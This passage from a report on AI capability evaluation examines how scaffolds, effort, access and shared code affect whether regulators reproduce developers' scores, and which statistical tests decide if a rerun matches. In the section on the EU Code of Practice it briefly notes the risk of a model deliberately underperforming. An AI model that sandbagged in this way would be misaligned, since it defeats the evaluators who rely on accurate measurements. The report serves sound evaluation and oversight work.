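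Starace had predicted that frontier models would show smaller gaps, but Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had the largest. On the easier tasks its gap was only 3 points, so elicitation may matter most on the difficult tasks that regulators care about. The size of the gaps is uncertain because the ReAct loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and Starace ran all the models with reasoning switched off.

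A software fault also crashed many of the Anthropic runs in the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 28-point figure leaves out those runs. If Starace had counted them as failures, the gap for Opus would have been 14 points, and the better scaffolds would have looked much less useful. Spotting such faults takes engineering skill and time, which a small regulatory team may not have.

In the clearest recent case of an outside team understating a model, Princeton's team scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, while the same model reached 78% in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had run the model in Claude Code, also found grading errors. Princeton's team checked the disputed answers by hand, removed one task that had become impossible, and arrived at a score of 95%.

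The grading errors had been hard to notice when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. They became obvious once a strong model began finding correct solutions that the test's makers had not anticipated. The effect of the scaffold also differed between models:

| Model | Princeton's scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
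| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Princeton's scaffold had been the better choice for Opus 4.1. The scaffold's makers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered stronger ones. In either case, a team could lose half the score by reusing a method that had recently worked well.

The industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) calls for both proper elicitation and consistent testing protocols across models. Princeton's results show that these aims can conflict. Using one scaffold for every model made the comparison consistent but hid much of what Opus 4.5 could do.

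### Outside teams that matched or beat developers

METR's comparison of scaffolds is the best evidence that an outside team won't necessarily score lower. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To allow for chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's plain ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%.

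METR tried to give the developers' tools a fair chance. It read transcripts from tasks where they had done unusually badly, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. But METR acknowledges that its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and both tools are mainly for work with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

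METR is also more experienced than most outside teams. According to Starace, it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in an earlier study of time horizons, and less on the rest. Its result shows that a skilled outside team does not need the developer's scaffold on some tasks, but a newly formed team might not do as well.

An outside company may also find abilities that a developer's tests did not show. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did about as well as its older model o3 on hacking challenges and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes the results of putting GPT-5 into the agent built by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. The agent's success rate on XBOW's internal tests rose to 79%, from 55% with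 a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. On real targets, it broke into nearly twice as many systems in the same time.

XBOW used different tasks rather than rerunning OpenAI's tests, and it compared GPT-5 with models from other companies. It also had a commercial interest in showing that its platform made a difference. Its result still suggests that GPT-5 was a larger advance in hacking than OpenAI's comparison with o3 implied, since XBOW had found o3 of little use in the same platform. De Moor and Ziegler do not dispute OpenAI's scores. OpenAI had cautioned that the scores were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

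Irregular, another outside company, was more cautious than XBOW about GPT-5. *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, Irregular's report on its work with OpenAI, concluded that the model was better than earlier ones but not yet a dependable tool for attackers. The two companies measured different things, so both may have been right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater hacking ability than pre-release testing had measured. However, few of these cases directly compare a developer with an outsider under the same conditions. Meta was an outsider when it tested GPT-4 Turbo, Palisade and DeepMind used different models, and XBOW and OpenAI used different tasks. The higher score often came from people who specialised in the task or had spent longer on it, whether or not they had built the model.

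### Skill, effort and access

More effort does not always produce a higher score. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, invited teams to enter AI agents in two hacking contests. In the first, which had 20 challenges, one team had spent about 500 hours building its agent and another 17 hours adapting existing tools. Palisade entered off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt about hacking contests. Each of the three agents solved 19 challenges.

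In the second, harder contest, the agent that had taken 500 hours solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's version of Claude Code solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its set-up to handle. In the easy contest, the 483 extra hours seemed to make no difference because all three agents were close to the maximum score. A regulator should not judge a team's skill at elicitation with a test that easy.

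A design that succeeds on one test may also fail on the next. The design Palisade used to score 95% on InterCode-CTF solved 14 of 20 challenges in the first contest and 2 of 62 in the second. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

These differences came mainly from skill, time and engineering. Palisade used OpenAI's models through the ordinary API, and Princeton's team could have bought Claude Code. But even a very skilled team will understate a model's ability if safeguards make it refuse and the developer will not supply a helpful-only version.

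Fine-tuning can also depend more on access than on money. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and some of the techniques they studied cost less than 0.01%, or $5,000. A regulator could afford the cheaper techniques but could use them only if the developer allowed it to fine-tune the snapshot.

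Outside researchers often do not test the best models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. The typical paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best publicly available model on Epoch AI's index of general ability, although the gap was only 3.52 points among papers that gave their test dates. This kind of understatement comes more from timing and access than from a lack of skill, and a regulator with the right model snapshot can avoid it.

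### Whether AI agents narrow the difference

AI agents can now do much of the routine work of elicitation, such as writing a scaffold, trying different prompts and looking for crashed runs. Louis Thomson built Prism, a system based on Claude Code, to run controlled experiments on evaluations. One agent, helped by three others, directs the investigation and varies a feature of the test to see how the results change. Prism found a flaw in the built-in graders of Agentic Misalignment, a published test. At Princeton, people had to find and confirm the grading errors.

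Such agents could help a small regulatory team more than a large developer, because the small team has more unfinished routine work. They could also narrow the gap between the two teams' scores by raising both towards the most the model can do. But the developer can use the same agents, and may have better ones that it has not released. No agent can make up for lacking a helpful-only version of the model or permission to fine-tune it.

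Automated elicitation also makes it easier to mistake a lucky prompt for a good one. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 20 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The best of the ten will score about 67% on average by chance alone. If an agent tries 100 such prompts, the best will score about 77%. The team can measure its chosen prompt's true success rate only by running it on new tasks.

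### What a record of effort would contain

The invented evaluation record covers elicitation in a single phrase: "we did our best to elicit its capabilities". A useful record of effort need not be much longer. For the same evaluation, it might read:

> Two engineers and a security tester spent 45 person-days on elicitation, using 30 tasks separate from the final 100. A plain ReAct agent solved 9 of the 30. The team then tried 38 prompts and four scaffolds, listed in the attached log with their scores, and kept the combination that solved the most (19). It did not fine-tune the model. Elicitation used about 3 billion tokens, and the best score did not rise in the last ten days of that work.

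Each part of this record would help a regulator judge the 62% or plan its own work:

| Entry | How a regulator could use it |
|---|---|
| People and person-days | To compare the developer's effort with its own and with an attacker's |
| Starting score and variants tried | To see which changes helped, and avoid repeating those that failed |
| How the team chose the best variant | To judge whether the choice may have been lucky |
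| Fine-tuning, with its data and compute | To decide whether it needs permission to fine-tune |
| Compute used for tuning | To estimate the cost of a similar search |
| Scores over time | To see whether the team stopped while the score was still rising |

AISI's protocol is a good template for the list of variants. Under it, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report negative as well as positive results, partly so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

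Developers' published plans are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one that ties the resources spent on elicitation to those available to likely attackers. The reviewers scored this part 75%, but wanted to know what resources the developer assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning.

A regulator can judge how much a difference in scores means if it has a record of the effort behind each one. If the developer reached 62% after 45 person-days and the regulator reached 48% after five, the regulator's score is probably lower because it did less elicitation. If the regulator spent 60 person-days with the same access and still reached only 48%, it should look for a mistake in one of the tests. If a developer reported a reassuring 30% after two person-days, the regulator would learn more from trying to beat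 that score than from reproducing it.

### What the Code requires of testers

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Developers must minimise the risk of understating a model's abilities, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, their elicitation must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and it must match the scaffolds and tools they expect customers to use with it. If a developer sells its model with an elaborate coding agent, testing it only in a plain ReAct loop would probably not be enough.

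The requirement to match attackers could be demanding. The ten professionals in the Code's example of an attacker would work about 400 person-days in just two months, almost nine times the effort in the invented record. The Code does not ask developers to state their person-days, but the AI Office could hardly tell whether a developer had met this requirement without a figure like that.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, a team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger it is testing for. The Code lists three signs of suitable expertise: a PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published or widely used evaluation method, and three years of relevant work. The team should also have adequate access to the model, results from earlier evaluations, enough computing power for reruns, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that lower the score.

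The Code's 20 business days must cover designing or adapting the test, fixing it, running it and analysing the results. According to Petrov and Volkov, Palisade needed five weeks, or about 25 business days, to raise GPT-4o's score on one high-school-level test. Work on the 500-hour contest agent would have occupied three people for all 20 days. Twenty days is probably long enough to repeat a test with the developer's scaffold, but short for a small team that must build and tune its own.

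Credentials are also an imperfect guide to skill at elicitation. Princeton's researchers designed CORE-Bench, the kind of achievement the Code lists, but they still measured 42% for a model that could reach 95%.

These appendices bind developers and the outside evaluators they appoint, but the AI Office could hold its own testers to the same standard. It has already proposed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and their independence from the developer's management, money and operations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office presented the system to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026. Participants generally welcomed it but raised some concerns, and the AI Office may still change its views.

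A practical exercise could supplement such a scoring system. The AI Office could give candidates an older model and a difficult test on which other teams had already achieved a high score, without telling them the score or the method. If a team reached 42% where others had reached 78%, the AI Office would know that low scores from that team were weak evidence that a model lacked a capability, even if the team was well qualified on paper.

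## What happened when outside teams repeated developers' tests

Earlier reruns by outside teams can help a regulator decide how much to trust a new one, but few teams have published both their own score and the score they were trying to match. The most discussed case involves a mathematics test rather than a test of a dangerous capability.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with outside experts. It has 300 problems across three tiers and another 50 exceptionally hard ones in a fourth (Our World in Data, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models*, 2026). A model gets one point for each correct final answer and nothing otherwise.

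In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that o3 had done this "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch tested o3 within days of its public release in April 2025 and measured about 10%, a difference far too large to be chance on a test with hundreds of problems.

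Epoch was in a stronger position than most regulators would be because it already had the problems, the answers and the grading program. But it lacked the model and settings from OpenAI's December test.

The gap may have arisen partly because the two teams used different problems. Epoch ran 290 and thought OpenAI might have run an earlier set of 180. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems. If Epoch's set included all the older problems, and o3 solved the same 45 and none of the 110 others, it would still have scored 15.5%. The change of problems could therefore explain only part of the gap.

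Extra computing power better explains the gap. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3, close to the one Epoch later measured, so the 25% was probably the most the model could reach with a very large compute budget. The size of the gap is plausible, since McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raised FrontierMath scores by about 12 points on average. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold than Epoch's, but outsiders had no description of it.

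Finally, the released model differed from the version tested in December. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a set of visual puzzles, said after the release that OpenAI had confirmed the difference. Customers therefore could not have repeated the December test exactly, even with perfect documentation.

| Possible cause | What outsiders knew | What would have settled it |
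|---|---|---|
| Different problems | The sizes of two versions of the test | The problem numbers, with a verdict for each |
| More computing power | That the settings were "aggressive", and a lower score on the same chart | The token budget, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them |
| A better scaffold | Nothing | The scaffold's code, or at least a description |
| A different model | That the released version was not the one tested in December | Access to the December snapshot |

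OpenAI could have answered the questions about problems and computing power in a few lines. A list of problem numbers would not have revealed the problems to the public, and Epoch already had them. Documentation about the model could only have shown Epoch that its test was not a true rerun.

Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI. Crouse notes in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and that it had not explained OpenAI's access to the problems when it first announced the partnership. If anything, these ties make the rerun more credible, since Epoch published a score that embarrassed its sponsor.

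### Three government institutes test one model

The best evidence of how much scores vary between public bodies comes from the joint exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This group used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first exercise was a pilot in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Anyone can download this model's weights, so there was little doubt about which model each team was testing.

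GSM8K, one of the tests, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Short descriptions of their methods would have been almost identical, yet the US measured 96.4% and Singapore 89.9%.

The institutes' technical staff, who were meeting weekly, shared their code and output logs to find the cause. They found that their programs read the answers differently and set different limits on how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the UK's was 94.8%.

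The US and corrected Singapore scores were also within 0.6 points of the 96.8% Meta had reported, also with eight examples and step-by-step reasoning. If Singapore had worked alone, its score would have been seven points below Meta's, and it might have suspected Meta of exaggerating. The institutes acknowledged that the test was probably too easy for current models, which makes the close agreement less impressive.

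The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They reported F1 scores, which combine how much of a model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gave.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no worked examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four worked examples | 77.5 |
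| US | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples | 82.7 |

The US team had spent extra time improving its prompt for the SQuAD 2.0 test. Its score was more than nine points above the UK's, although none of the three teams had made a mistake. The description "we tested the model on SQuAD 2.0" would fit all three results.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that reruns of developers' tests often reveal similar problems, such as coding errors in the original test and biased scoring. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large these errors usually are.

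### Sharing the code from the start

The Network changed its approach after the pilot. For the cybersecurity tests in its second exercise, in February 2025, members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the UK institute's Inspect software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their results. But the UK ran both cybersecurity tests itself, so there were no separate scores to reconcile.

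The language tests in the same exercise came closer to a rerun. Singapore tested two open models in ten languages. Australia and Japan then independently repeated the Mandarin and Japanese parts with the same settings but slightly different inference environments (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The paired scores could have shown how much the environment alone matters, but the Network left them out of its summary.

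Members found it harder to agree on grading. In six of the ten languages, the human graders and the AI grader disagreed about more than 5% of the replies, and in Japanese they disagreed about 18.9%. Human graders also disagreed with one another. In one case, the model gave similar replies in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the reply was detailed enough to act on. The Network concluded that its marking schemes needed more work.

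The third exercise included AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on the 40 professional-level hacking tasks in Cybench and 79 from the easier InterCode-CTF. The institutes shared code for connecting the models to Inspect and began with the same baseline settings, which were a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied different settings.

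Most of the changes had little effect. Seah and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from adding reasoning instructions to the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools. Only a higher temperature clearly lowered scores, and only for one of the two models. This suggests that the small differences that remain once teams share code may matter less. But the confidence intervals were wide, and the researchers organised the results by setting rather than comparing the institutes' baseline scores.

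Shared code can also make every team repeat the same fault. One InterCode prompt referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, the test environment could not reach a file on the internet, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such environment problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, though the tasks were often still solvable another way.

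The write-up of the exercise is inconsistent about which model is sensitive to temperature. In the detailed results, a higher temperature hurts Model E and has little effect on Model F, but the closing list of findings mistakenly swaps the two models. UK AISI's short summary, *International joint testing exercise*, has the same error. A team trying to repeat the exercise from the summary alone would therefore have watched the temperature on the wrong model.

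The number of countries involved also makes these exercises look larger than they were. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in the third exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, translated others into Kiswahili and graded the results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

### Singapore and Korea build the same test separately

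The Singapore and Korean institutes published the comparison most similar to rebuilding an agent test from a description. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive information while doing them. Each institute wrote six of the tasks.

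The teams agreed on the tasks, the marking criteria, the AI grader and the main features of the scaffold. Each then built its own software, partly to find out whether this would change the results. Singapore's team limited agents to 60 steps and had them talk directly to a user simulated by another AI model. Korea's team limited the conversation to 150 messages and required agents to call a tool to talk to the simulated user. Some of Korea's tools were live services, while Singapore used local copies and imitations.

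The table shows how often each model completed a task while meeting every correctness and safety criterion. Each model attempted each task ten times with each team's software.

| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
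| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other, which is surprisingly close for software that two teams built separately. Part of the remaining difference on Korea's tasks arises because Singapore left out 17 runs that reached its step limit, while no run reached Korea's limit. If those 17 count as failures, Singapore's scores become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, and every gap on Korea's tasks is less than two points.

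The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. The model did the job correctly in 35 of 60 runs with Singapore's software but only 21 of 60 with Korea's, which ranked it first of the three models in Singapore's results and last in Korea's. Safety does not explain the gap, because the model met every safety criterion in all 60 runs with Singapore's software and in 59 with Korea's.

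Baek and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The grader is unlikely to be responsible, since both teams used the same grader model and human reviewers agreed with it on at least 96% of the criteria they checked for Model B on these tasks. That leaves the tools, the limits and the simulated user. The teams could find out which was responsible by swapping one part at a time, for example by running Korea's agent with Singapore's simulated user.

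Similar overall scores can also hide differences in what a test covered. With Korea's software, Model C often failed before it could have leaked anything. There was nothing to judge for 19.1% of the safety criteria on Korea's tasks, compared with 2.5% in the runs that Singapore counted. The two teams' overall success rates for this model still differed by only about one point.

Baek and colleagues concluded that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even with the same test data. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance.

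### Whether more material brings closer agreement

The table below also includes two comparisons from earlier sections, which cover Epoch AI's scores on the science test GPQA and Hugging Face's MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B. Meta's paper had reported an MMLU score of 63.4% for LLaMA-65B.

| What the second team had | Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| The test, but not the developer's settings or tested model | Epoch AI and OpenAI, o3 on FrontierMath | About 15 points |
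| A public test and its own code | Epoch AI and developers, GPQA | Not significant |
| A public test and another team's version of the code | Hugging Face and Meta, MMLU | 14.6 points |
| The same examples and a similar method, but separate code | US and Singapore, GSM8K | 6.5 points |
| The same tasks, criteria and grader, but separate code | Singapore and Korea, office tasks | 1 to 5 points in five cases, 23 in one |
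| The test's original code | Hugging Face and Meta, MMLU | 0.2 points |
| The other team's code and logs | US and Singapore, GSM8K | 0.2 points |

Agreement seems to improve when teams have the code. The GSM8K result is the most direct evidence, because the same two teams tested the same model before and after they shared their work. But it may overstate the benefit of sharing, because the teams knew each other's scores while they were looking for errors, and people tend to stop looking once the numbers match.

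GPQA is an exception. Epoch AI matched the developers' results without their code, probably because the test is short and public and changes to its prompt have little effect on strong models' scores. A test's complexity may therefore matter as much as the amount of material the second team receives. Agent tests are much more complicated, so a regulator should expect to need more help with them.

None of these comparisons involved a developer actively helping the second team, or a team that had only a written description of the test. Even Epoch, which knew almost nothing about OpenAI's settings, had the test itself. None of these teams rebuilt a private test of a dangerous capability from a model report.

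The sample is also very small and probably unrepresentative. Journalists wrote about o3 because the scores disagreed, and a rerun that matched would have attracted little attention. Apart from the Singapore and Korea exercise, the comparisons in the table cover mathematics, science and general knowledge. A regulator that rebuilt the invented cyber evaluation and scored 52% instead of the developer's 62% could not tell from these cases whether a ten-point gap was normal.

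## Deciding whether a rerun matches the original

Suppose a regulator reruns the invented cyber evaluation and the model solves 51 of the 100 tasks, where the developer reported 62. Someone has to decide whether this confirms the developer's result. Scientists who repeat one another's experiments often face this problem and have not agreed on a solution. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 measures of agreement and concluded that none is best in general, because each suits a different question.

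Whether a rerun counts as a match can depend on the measure used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 13 measures gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

### Five definitions of a match

Most definitions use the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula, where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks:

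SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error is about 4.9 points for the developer's 62% and 5.0 points for the regulator's 51%. The calculations below assume one attempt per task and treat the two runs as independent, as if the regulator had drawn 100 new tasks from the same pool.

The most familiar criterion is that the two scores, s₁ and s₂, do not differ significantly. The regulator divides the difference by its standard error:

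z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If z, the difference between the scores divided by its standard error, lies between −1.96 and 1.96, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Here the difference is 11 points and its standard error is about 7, so z is about 1.6 and the scores match by this test.

Small, careless reruns pass this test too easily. If the regulator had run only ten tasks and the model had solved four, z would be about 1.4, and 40% would count as matching 62%. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that a non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. In a very large rerun, even a trivial difference becomes significant. *Replicability* (2025) argues that some variation between studies is unavoidable, so testing whether the difference is exactly zero has little value.

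Another criterion is whether the rerun falls inside the original's prediction interval, the range in which a repeat should usually land. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, derive the interval from the original result and the two sample sizes. For a pass-or-fail test of this size, it is approximately:

s₁ ± 1.96 × √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₁(1 − s₁)/n₂)

This gives a range of about 48.5% to 75.5%, so the rerun's 51% matches. It would not have matched if the regulator had used the original's 95% confidence interval, 52.5% to 71.5%. That interval covers uncertainty about the model's true score but does not include the chance error in the rerun. In simulations by Spence and Stanley, 95% confidence intervals contained only about 83 to 84% of repeats of the same size, so a regulator using them would wrongly reject about one in six perfect reruns.

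Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The teams first agree on an equivalence margin, Δ, the largest difference they will treat as no difference. The rerun then has to show that the true difference is smaller than Δ. In the method that Lakens describes, this means that the whole 90% interval for the difference must lie between −Δ and Δ:

(s₁ − s₂) ± 1.645 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For scores of 62% and 51%, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 22.5 points, extending far beyond a 5-point margin. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) credits Anderson and Maxwell with proposing this kind of test for replications in 2016.

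A regulator may care more about whether both scores fall on the same side of a risk threshold, T. Steiner, Sheehan and Wong, in *Correspondence Measures for Assessing Replication Success*, call criteria of this kind conclusion-based, because they compare what the two studies concluded and ignore the distance between the results. One version counts a score as clearly above the threshold only if:

s − 1.96 × SE > T

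Both raw scores are above 50%, but only the developer's is clearly above it. The regulator's 95% interval runs from about 41% to 61%.

Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, object that a cutoff can give opposite verdicts on nearly identical results. They prefer to report the probability that the true value exceeds the threshold. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, that probability is about 99% based on the developer's run and 58% based on the regulator's. If both runs measured the same thing, combining them gives about 97%, which shows that the rerun weakened the case for concern only slightly.

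Finally, if both teams tested several models, they can check whether the models came out in the same order. Heyard and colleagues list correlation among the measures in use, and the usual one for rankings is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. A value of 1 means that both runs rank the models in the same order. But a regulator whose weak scaffold lowered every model's score by 20 points would still get a 1, even if several models had dropped below the threshold. Models with similar scores can also swap ranks by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluation results, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

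| Criterion | Result for 62% and 51% | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | z is about 1.6 | Yes |
| Inside the original's 95% prediction interval | 51% lies between 48.5% and 75.5% | Yes |
| Equivalence within 5 points | The 90% interval is −0.5 to 22.5 points | Not shown |
| Same side of the 50% threshold, raw scores | Both are above | Yes |
| Same side of the threshold, allowing for chance | Only the developer's score is clearly above | No |
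| Same ranking | The teams tested only one model | Cannot tell |

Steiner and colleagues propose a "correspondence test" that combines the tests for difference and equivalence. Its four possible outcomes are equivalence, difference, a difference too small to matter, and indeterminacy. The invented rerun is indeterminate, since it showed neither a difference nor equivalence. "Indeterminate" describes the result better than "match" or "mismatch" because the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to more than 20 points.

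### How many tasks it takes to show a match

With 100 independent tasks per run, a rerun would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin even if it and the original both scored 62%, because the 90% interval around the zero difference would extend about 11 points in each direction. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* gives the general rule that success is impossible when the margin is smaller than the half-width of the interval. Each run would need about 510 tasks for two scores of 62% to pass.

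Since two scores are rarely identical, a realistic test needs more tasks than that. Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, which for pass-or-fail tasks becomes:

n = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² × s(1 − s) / Δ²

With the usual 5% error rate, z_α is 1.645. If the regulator wants an 80% chance of passing when the true scores are equal, z_β/2 is about 1.28. For a score of 62% and a margin of 5 points, each run needs about 1,600 independent tasks, far more than the invented evaluation has.

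The regulator can reduce this number by using the developer's tasks and comparing the results task by task. A task that was hard in one run will usually be hard in the other, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Miller's formula for a paired comparison subtracts the part that the two runs share, where r is the correlation between their results:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

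Suppose the 62 and 51 successes overlapped like this:

| | Regulator's run solved it | Regulator's run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run solved it | 44 | 18 |
| Developer's run failed | 7 | 31 |

With a correlation of about 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.0 points to 4.9. This raises z to about 2.25, so the difference is significant, although the same two totals match in an independent comparison. A regulator that has only the developer's total cannot make the paired comparison.

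At this level of correlation, pairing roughly halves the number of tasks needed to show equivalence, to about 800. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar reduction when comparing different models across many benchmarks. Results from two runs of the same snapshot should usually be even more alike.

Running each task more times also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several attempts reduces only prediction noise, but that is often the larger of the two in a paired comparison. Wang estimates that using both pairing and averaging lowers the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

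An example from Miller, in which task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, gives a rough estimate for the cyber evaluation. If both teams used the same 100 tasks and their set-ups were truly equivalent, about 12 attempts per task from each team would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, the regulator's share would cost about $12,000.

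The regulator can show equivalence by repeating its run only if the developer also made many attempts at each task. With one attempt per task, the developer's score has a chance error of about 4 points even on a fixed set of tasks, so no number of repeats by the regulator could show equivalence within 5 points unless somebody also reran the developer's set-up.

### A fixed set of tasks or a wider ability

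Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of error depends on what the regulator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the particular items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar items the test might have contained.

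To check the developer's report by rerunning its 100 tasks, a regulator compares benchmark accuracy. To judge how good the model is at hacking, the regulator needs generalized accuracy, with error bars that account for the choice of tasks. If the regulator writes 100 new tasks instead, it can compare only generalized accuracy, and only if both sets represent the same wider pool of tasks.

The usual formula for the standard error suits generalized accuracy, but NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that it makes error bars too wide for benchmark accuracy. The summary also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same can happen with two runs of one model, so the regulator's agent might be clearly worse on these 100 tasks without good evidence that it is worse at hacking in general.

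Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability. When they tried it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, they got narrower error bars for generalized accuracy, but the method requires extra assumptions about the data.

The method also shows how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems, but their answers to each question were more consistent on the table problems. A rerun of the table problems would therefore need fewer attempts per question than a rerun of the logic problems.

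### Why one team's error bars are too narrow

The calculations so far assume that two scores differ only by chance. But they can also differ because a second team has its own software, staff and interpretation of the instructions. Different laboratories have the same problem when they measure the same sample, and the international standard ISO 5725 provides a way to handle it.

Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, explain the standard's basic model. A measurement y is the sum of the general average m, a laboratory effect B and a random error e:

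y = m + B + e

When one laboratory repeats its own measurement (repeatability), only e varies. In this standard, reproducibility describes results from different laboratories with different operators and equipment, so B varies too. The variances add up:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

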